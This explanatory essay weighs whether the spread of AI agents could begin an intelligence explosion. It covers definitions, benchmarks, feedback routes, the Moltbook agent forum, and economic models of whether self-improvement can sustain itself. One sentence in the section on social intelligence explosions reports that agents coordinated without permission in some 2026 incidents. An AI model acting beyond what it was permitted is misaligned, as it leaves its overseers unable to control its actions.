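# Could the spread of AI agents be the start of an intelligence explosion, and how probable is it?

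## What the question asks and how to state it so that it can be checked

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do that work better, and the cycle repeats. For decades people discussed the idea mostly in popular books, science fiction and internet forums. It has become a practical question because the companies that build AI now give much of the work of improving it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser, with little or no human input between steps. Given a broken program, for example, an agent looks for the fault, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot suggests a fix.

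*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how the company's own employees changed the way they used AI to write code over about three years. Until 2025, they pasted short pieces of code from a chat window into their files. Agents then began writing and editing whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

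Some researchers think the spread of AI agents is how an intelligence explosion begins, while others see it as a large but ordinary gain in productivity. Much of that disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount is about terminology. "Recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" each have several meanings, and a probability for one meaning may be badly wrong for another.

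### What AI research consists of, and how people measure its results

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding which ideas to try next). An improvement might start as an idea, such as a new way to order the training examples. Someone turns it into code and tries it on a small model. If the small model gets better, a larger test follows, and a few ideas are eventually used in a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the finished model. Researchers call skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing "research taste", and Anthropic says people are still better at this than AI.

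Companies need computing power, or compute, for the final training run, for the experiments that precede it and for running the agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experimental work. Research also reduces the compute needed for a given result. By the paper's figure, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI can help find savings like that, there is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

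Two common measures of AI progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic's own version, the AECI. Each combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The points have no natural unit, so a model with twice the score is not twice as clever, and "twice as fast" progress only means that scores rise by twice as many points per year.

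The other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a twelve-hour time horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much faster. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took them from a couple of seconds to eight hours, averaged the times of the successful attempts, and gave the same tasks to twelve models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 3 could manage four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour ones two years later.

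### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The argument for an explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) later writers usually cite as a work of 1965. As premises and a conclusion it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
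3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on step 4. Suppose the first machine can build a successor 10% better than itself, that successor can manage only another 1%, and the next 0.1%. If the pattern continues, the improvements never stop, but they add up to only about 11%. Good rules this out with the word "unquestionably" and gives no argument. Cunningham and colleagues object to the same step because an explosion may not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or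 if the loop has to wait for some input that AI cannot supply.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers involved.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into stages, from AI at the level of an average person, to AI above the most intelligent person, to AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each stage with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention.

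Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned step 4 into a question about a quantity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He borrows the number k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent number is for intelligence that AI reinvests in making itself more intelligent. He calls the result a "fizzle" if the number is well below 1. If it is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", a gradual rise in the growth rate that gives people some chance to react. Only a value far above 1 gives an explosion. He cautions that the nuclear analogy illustrates the question but does not answer it.

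### One phrase, several events

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) includes three alarmed statements about different events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, spoke of an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, spoke of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR spoke of extreme superintelligence. A disaster on the scale Christiano described doesn't require an intelligence explosion, which could, at least in principle, happen without such a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds further events that people conflate under the word "timelines": when humans drop out of AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when an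 AI takeover becomes visible.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary more than those of the other terms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that under some definitions, almost any technology in human history would qualify. Anthropic uses a strict definition, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also gives the strict definition and reports METR's finding that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control of the work.

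Google's leaders use the term more loosely. *2027*, in the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It reports that he meant researchers and models working together on the next models, which is not RSI by Anthropic's definition. From here on, RSI means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. This covers both Anthropic's and Brin's uses of the term, so any claim about RSI must also be clear about whether people are still involved.

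"Intelligence explosion" also has a strict sense. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. An old calculation of Yudkowsky's, which Chalmers quotes, shows how this is mathematically possible. Suppose AI systems with human-level ability take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Mathematicians call a point like that a singularity; in popular use the word means little more than change too fast for people to foresee. Chalmers concedes that a literal infinity is physically impossible, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he requires only a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level.

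Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the infinite case from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This distinction is more useful for estimating a probability because nobody can observe an infinity, but progress could plausibly sustain its own acceleration for a few years before reaching a limit, which would matter a great deal.

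The AI Futures Project goes about it differently and defines its milestones by what a company would choose:

- Automated Coder, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*: roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
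- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), in the same update: AI that can automate all white-collar work.
- Superintelligence, in the group's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions don't depend on a test that AI could max out. But no company will ever face exactly the choice they describe, so someone has to guess what it would have done. They also describe abilities, so meeting them wouldn't show that progress is fast enough to count as an explosion. SAR is close to full automation of AI research, which means that AI can do every part of the research at least as well as the best human researchers. SAR is slightly easier to reach because a company might prefer a huge, fast AI workforce even if it is still mediocre at some part of the job.

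The November update forecasts SAR but has "intelligence explosion" in its title, which makes sense only if SAR quickly leads to an intelligence explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz says explicitly that it does. Cunningham and colleagues deny that full automation is enough to cause one. Two people can therefore agree on the month SAR will arrive and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

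### Three events and two dates

Three claims cover most of what people are arguing about, and each needs a probability of its own.

- AI-driven acceleration: AI capabilities rise at least twice as fast as in 2024-25, mostly because AI does research work.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing.
- Intelligence explosion: ten years of progress at the 2024-25 pace happen within one year, mostly through AI doing the research.

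The dates are the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. If a claim is about a pace, the full year over which the pace is measured has to end by the date. Using two dates separates people who expect an explosion almost at once from those who expect it only after several more rounds of research and chip-building.

An intelligence explosion is always an AI-driven acceleration too, since ten times the old pace is more than twice the old pace, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Self-sustaining acceleration could happen without an explosion if it were gradual and ended long before ten years of progress fit into one. An explosion could also happen without self-sustaining acceleration, if a rapidly growing supply of chips drove part of the speedup and progress would have stalled had that supply stopped growing.

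The natural measure of AI-driven acceleration is how fast the ECI score of the best model at any company, released or not, rises over at least twelve months. Anthropic's trend line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, so a doubling on that scale means about 27 points a year. The measure should cover every company because a firm that has fallen behind can double its own pace just by catching up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI before its strong models of 2026.

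Even so, the answer depends a good deal on the method and the benchmark. METR's estimate for Anthropic is around double the old pace, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which fall on both sides of the line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures and found no acceleration in one, which came from a coding test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the pace of 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

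The words "mostly because AI does research work" are even harder to check, because you can't tell from a benchmark score who did the research. Checking them requires evidence from inside the companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

No one can observe self-sustaining acceleration directly, because no company will stop hiring and buying chips to see what happens, so the test has to be a calculation. Acceleration is self-sustaining if, with outside inputs constant, a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%. This is hard to calculate because data are missing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending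 divides between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

An intelligence explosion ought to be the easiest of the three to notice, but both standard measures would probably stop working before they registered it. On Anthropic's scale, it would mean about 136 points in a year. On the time horizon measure, even at the older and slower trend of a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. That would turn twelve hours into nearly 800 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. METR cannot pay someone to do a task that long and time them. The measure is already near its limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at "at least" 16 hours and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

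Benchmarks generally saturate, meaning that the best models score near 100% and further gains no longer show. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from a few percent to saturation in two years.

Time horizons may also overstate progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that they greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle, because tests favour tidy problems that a machine can mark. If he is right, a chart could show an explosion while research moved at a much more ordinary speed. Because the charts can also saturate, the fallback is a judgement, made within a year of the deadline, by people with inside access to the companies who can look at unreleased models and at whether people or AI did the research. This is less satisfying than a number on a chart.

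### Why only hindsight can show a beginning

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, scored about one point above the same trend, within the error bars. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so this settles little, but it shows that one more data point can make an apparent take-off look ordinary again. Todd gives several explanations for the Mythos jump that don't involve a take-off: a fluke, a company catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute, which brings forward progress that would have come later and cannot continue at the same rate.

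A real speed-up can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training much more than others, so they expect "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips works at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. While that gain lasts, the data could meet every condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but the acceleration would stop once another part of the process became the bottleneck.

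Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates the difficulty. Each time the operators pulled a control rod out another six inches, the neutron level climbed and then levelled off. Then Enrico Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing, which it did, doubling every two minutes. Someone who watched only the pen trace would at first have had a hard time telling the last climb from the earlier ones. Fermi could tell because he had calculated k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused. No one has a calculation of that quality for AI, so we can judge whether the spread of agents was the start of an intelligence explosion only after we see how it turns out.

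The agents of 2026 would count as the start of an intelligence explosion if one happens and people can later trace it to those agents. This requires that AI's contribution to AI research kept growing, never stalled for more than about a year, and did not need a separate human discovery of a different kind of AI to restart its growth.

### Three probabilities, with and without a slowdown

All the probabilities at issue are personal, meaning that they measure how strongly one person believes a claim and are subject to the rules of probability. In arguments, people often substitute one of these three for another: the probability that an explosion ever happens, that it happens by a given date, and that today's spread of agents is its beginning.

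The probability that an explosion ever happens must be at least as high as the other two, because each of the other claims implies it. Neither of those two implies the other. An explosion in 2030 might come from a new kind of AI that owes little to today's agents, and today's agents might lead without a break to an explosion in 2035, too late for either deadline. The most useful answer to the question in the title is the probability that an explosion happens by the date and grows out of today's agents. To illustrate with invented figures, someone who gives 25% to an explosion by the end of 2030, and thinks there is an 80% chance that such an explosion would have grown out of today's agents, should answer 20%. The same person could consistently give 60% to an explosion ever happening, and a headline might quote any of these three figures.

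Each number also needs two versions, one that assumes no deliberate slowdown and one that allows for it, because people can decide to slow AI development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on all the leading companies to do so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The AI Futures Project assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in its November forecasts. Someone who agrees with the project on every technical point but expects governments to step in may give a much lower figure for the same event.

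A deliberate slowdown here means that companies or governments choose to hold back frontier development for at least several months. Shortages of chips, electricity or money do not count. They are ordinary obstacles, and the estimate for a world without a slowdown should include their effects. Chalmers likewise does not let "defeater" mean anything that would prevent a singularity, because the claim that a singularity will occur absent defeaters would then be nearly trivial.

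The answers to the two versions can be combined by weighting each by the probability of its condition. To use invented figures again, a person who puts an explosion at 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and who thinks a slowdown 30% likely, should give 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%, overall. Keeping the parts separate also makes the forecasts easier to judge after the deadline. If 2030 ends without an explosion and nobody slowed down, that is strong evidence against a forecast of 95% for a world without a slowdown, but only weak evidence against a forecast of 40%. If it ends without an explosion after a two-year pause, the outcome barely tests either figure.

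## Deciding which uses of agents can feed back into AI progress

A use of AI agents feeds back into AI progress only if something the agents produce goes into building better AI. Most agents do work unrelated to AI, such as booking travel, answering customers, looking things up and writing ordinary business software. A better booking agent saves its user time but doesn't directly improve the next AI model.

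Agents could plausibly contribute to AI progress in four ways. They can do AI research themselves, earn money that pays for computing power, and produce records of their work that can become training data. Groups of agents might also do things that a single agent cannot. These routes differ greatly in strength and speed, and money is the easiest to measure but not the most important.

### Agents doing research inside AI companies

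A company trains a model and its staff use agents running on it to code experiments, run them and help interpret the results. If this work leads to a cheaper training method, the company uses it for its next model, and agents running on that model do the same research faster or better. The company can complete this loop internally, without new customers or factories.

The speed of the loop is the main reason to take this route seriously. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and colleagues make this point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper whose authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The slowest step is often the training run, which can take three months or more, so a full cycle would take at least several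 months if every improvement needed a new run. Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips without setting off an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the difference this time may be how much of the work the machines do. If AI does half of a hypothetical research project and becomes ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time, because the human half takes as long as before. If AI does 95% of the project, the same gain makes the project almost seven times faster.

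If AI reaches expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ. They say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, but are probably getting close.

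Companies certainly use agents this way. By September 2026, Claude models were making 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. How much of the research this replaces is still uncertain. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", but notes that people still choose the research goals and check the results.

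### Agents earning money that buys computing power

The second route runs through the wider economy. Businesses pay an AI company for agents, and the company spends part of that revenue on running them. It uses the rest, together with investors' money, to order more compute. Once a supplier has built the data centre and installed the chips, the AI company can run more experiments and train larger models. If this produces a better model, more businesses pay for agents.

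The first steps are easy to document. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. At the end of 2025, it earned only about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. It now has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, although the two companies count revenue differently.

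Large customers seem likely to keep buying AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the executives, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. The survey didn't cover small companies, so it is little help in judging how far agents have spread among them.

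Spending on data centres is larger still. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720-740 billion. They spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

This money reaches AI research slowly, because data centres and chip factories take years to build. Investors shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private share sale in November 2026, partly from chipmakers and cloud companies that sell it compute. Its long-term commitments, almost all for compute, come to about $900 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter, though only about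 $71 billion falls due within a year.

The building boom depends at least as much on what investors expect agents to earn as on what agents earn today, and those expectations can fall quickly. PYMNTS reports that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

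Even if funding continues, it may only sustain the earlier pace of progress. Compute was already growing fast in 2024-25, and it would have to grow even faster to speed up progress through this route alone. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has nearly tripled in two years. Another tripling would take it past $2 trillion a year in 2028.

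Under the definitions used here, progress that comes purely from more chips counts as neither AI-driven nor self-sustaining acceleration. Money counts towards an explosion mainly when it pays for more research agents and more experiments, so the second route supplements the first. In the short run it can even hinder the first, because paying customers and researchers use the same kind of chips, which are scarce. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

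### Why wide adoption says little about an explosion

We would expect agents to spread quickly if an intelligence explosion were beginning, but also if they were merely very useful software, so their rapid spread is only weak evidence of an explosion. It does count against the view that agents are useless, but few people who doubt an explosion believe that.

Adoption isn't necessary for an intelligence explosion either. A company with enough money from investors could keep its best model private, use it only for research, and start an explosion with hardly any customers, so outsiders wouldn't see it in the sales figures.

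Revenue can also diverge from capability over short periods. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, yet its annualised revenue at the end of the month was still about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Gupta reports these figures from The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, and adds that a billing error had temporarily undercharged many users. The models had also been out for only two weeks, so the flat revenue is not evidence that AI research had stalled. Nor is the fall in Anthropic's revenue growth, from over 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Such a slowdown is not a reason to lower the probability of an explosion, just as fast adoption alone is not a reason to raise it.

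### Records of agents' work as training data

When an agent attempts a task, it leaves a record of what it tried and what happened. If a company can tell whether the attempt succeeded, it can train a model to do more of what worked. The improved model succeeds at harder tasks, and the company can use the records of those tasks to train the next model.

Chan and colleagues say that recent AI progress in mathematics and coding has relied on training in which models learn from their own attempts. Such training may become more important, because internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

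For AI progress, the number of agents in use matters less than whether anyone can check their work. Automatic tests can check a program, but nobody reliably grades sales emails, and in fields like biology checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. Customers supply variety, but a company can also produce checkable records itself by running its own agents on tasks with automatic tests. AI research suits this unusually well because an agent can change some training code and measure whether a small model now learns faster. The link between agent use and AI progress is therefore strong for research and coding, but weak for most of what agents do elsewhere.

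One cycle probably takes months, since a company can train on new records without building anything, though nobody seems to have published a figure. The best evidence that outsiders value such records is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint says this probably includes other AI companies training their models on Claude's responses. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, an unknown part of which came from rival AI companies. But this may not contribute much to the feedback loop, because a company that copies a stronger model's answers is mostly catching up.

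### Could an intelligence explosion be social?

Good imagined one machine designing a better one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think this picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. All three belong to a research team at Google called Paradigms of Intelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and law let institutions plan for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could run grain accounts without understanding the economy they served.
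2. Reasoning in AI models is already partly social. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several points of view while working on a problem. Strengthening this back-and-forth caused the models to do better on hard problems.
3. Agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results, and eventually they could do this by the billion, alongside people.
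4. So the next leap will come from many agents and people interacting, and will look more like a growing city than a single rising mind.

The paper says that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but it uses the term for a broad historical category that also includes language and bureaucracy. Someone could accept every step of the paper's argument and still think it unlikely that AI will make ten years of progress in one year.

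An obvious objection is that coordination alone doesn't make better models. A thousand copies of a model can divide up a long job and catch some of one another's mistakes, but they tend to share the same blind spots, and the underlying model is unchanged when they finish. Better organisation might therefore give one large gain that doesn't lead to further gains. The second step of the argument partly supports this objection, because the models' internal debates increased when developers trained them with rewards for accurate answers. The lasting improvement therefore came from training.

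Evans and colleagues could draw a good reply from their own historical example. The scribe's brain was probably much like ours, yet human societies have learned an enormous amount since then because they kept what they learned. Agents can also keep what they learn, as code, notes and tools, and a community of them might go on improving for a long time while using the same model. Standard benchmarks score one model at a time, so they could miss much of that improvement.

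The reply shows that collective progress is possible, but human institutions took thousands of years to achieve it. For an explosion, the agents would have to work together on AI research, or companies would have to train new models on the results. A group of agents may form and finish a job within hours, but the fourth route can improve AI only as fast as that research or training allows. It is easy to find evidence that agents can coordinate, as they did without permission in some incidents in 2026, but much harder to find evidence that their coordination has produced better AI than the same compute would otherwise have produced.

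### Moltbook, or mistaking spread for take-off

Evans and colleagues mention the platform Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of the future they describe. Moltbook is also the clearest case so far of people taking the spread of agents for the start of an intelligence explosion.

Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, is an online forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. People created agents, often with a free program called OpenClaw, gave them simple personalities and told them to join. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos about the end of humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook the "very early stages of the singularity" (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). The AI researcher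 Andrej Karpathy first called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and later a "dumpster fire".

By early February the site claimed over 1.6 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. One Wiz researcher said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. He found that a person could post as any agent on the site, and that there was no way to tell such posts from an agent's own.

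Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. If a person tells it to post immediately, the intervals become less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

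His percentages are less certain than they look. Irregular timing can have causes other than human involvement, and Li found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human involvement in the content of its posts. His main check relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, but this mainly shows that their owners were paying attention, not that they were writing the posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another analysis of the site, concludes that public data alone cannot settle how much of the activity humans prompted.

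Even agents that posted on schedule had only limited independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners wrote files that set out each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, did find some social behaviour. The agents responded strongly to social rewards and picked up the norms of particular communities, though they rarely engaged in real dialogue.

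Even if every post on Moltbook had come from an agent acting on its own, the site would not have been the start of an intelligence explosion, because nothing on it fed back into the models. The agents ran on models that AI companies had already trained, and a forum conversation doesn't change a model unless someone trains on it. The conversations would also have made poor training material. Li cites an earlier analysis in which over 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates.

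The forum kept growing, to more than 2.8 million registered agents and 12 million comments according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *Form Without Function* (2026) found that when the site changed its instructions to agents, the amount they posted and commented could shift overnight, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same. The study concludes that only changes to the underlying models would alter the tone and vocabulary.

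## Calculating whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

If agents take over a large part of AI research, better AI will mean more research effort, but each improvement will also use up one of the easier ideas, so the next will take more work. I. J. Good assumed that the first effect is stronger. Economists compare the two effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and most recent calculations about an intelligence explosion use versions of it.

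### The standard model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much. Let E be research effort, the amount of research work going on at a given time. The model is one line:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many get less than twice as much done. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0.5 and the team stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so two doublings halve it.

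With human researchers alone, progress therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Put A in place of E, and the two powers combine:

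growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as A rises, with no outside help, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. People usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. Since r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, researchers can estimate it from the history of human research.

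Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

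### Two cases in numbers

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If ideas run out a little faster, with β = 0.75, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling time.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth doubling alone | 0.54 | 2.5 |
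| First five doublings together | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| First thirty doublings together | 13 | 197 |
| Infinitely many doublings | 15 | never |

On paper, efficiency in the first case becomes infinite after about 15 times as long as the first doubling took, for the same reason as in Yudkowsky's example of computer speeds. Progress is still gradual for most of that time. Ten doublings make efficiency about a thousand times higher, but by the end of them progress is only twice as fast as at the start. If the first doubling took six months, all ten would take almost four years. Someone with noisy data on the first three or four doublings could easily fail to tell the two cases apart.

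An r above 1 means that progress speeds up, but not necessarily suddenly. The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the model takes 29 times the length of the first doubling to reach infinity.

An intelligence explosion would add about 136 points in a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 ECI points. If the two scales are comparable and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion needs about 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain in efficiency. If r is 1.2, 30 doublings fit into a year only if the first takes four weeks or less. Efficiency has recently doubled about every seven and a half months, so automation would have to make software research about eight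 times faster at the start. There would also have to be a billionfold improvement left to find. If r is 0.8, the 30 doublings together take almost 200 times as long as the first. A growing supply of chips would make an explosion easier in both cases.

### Estimating r from past research

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Forethought collected such estimates in March 2025. Of these, Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which compares the falling amount of computing needed to train a system with the rising number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that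 solve a standard type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the image-recognition figure in three ways. It leaves out gains from better use of a model after its main training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. It also counts only more efficient ways to achieve old abilities, and including new abilities might double r again. These two adjustments give a best guess of about 1 to 4. The third lowers the estimate, because all the data come from years when computing power grew quickly. That growth let researchers run more experiments, and each new scale of hardware brought new easy ideas. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2.

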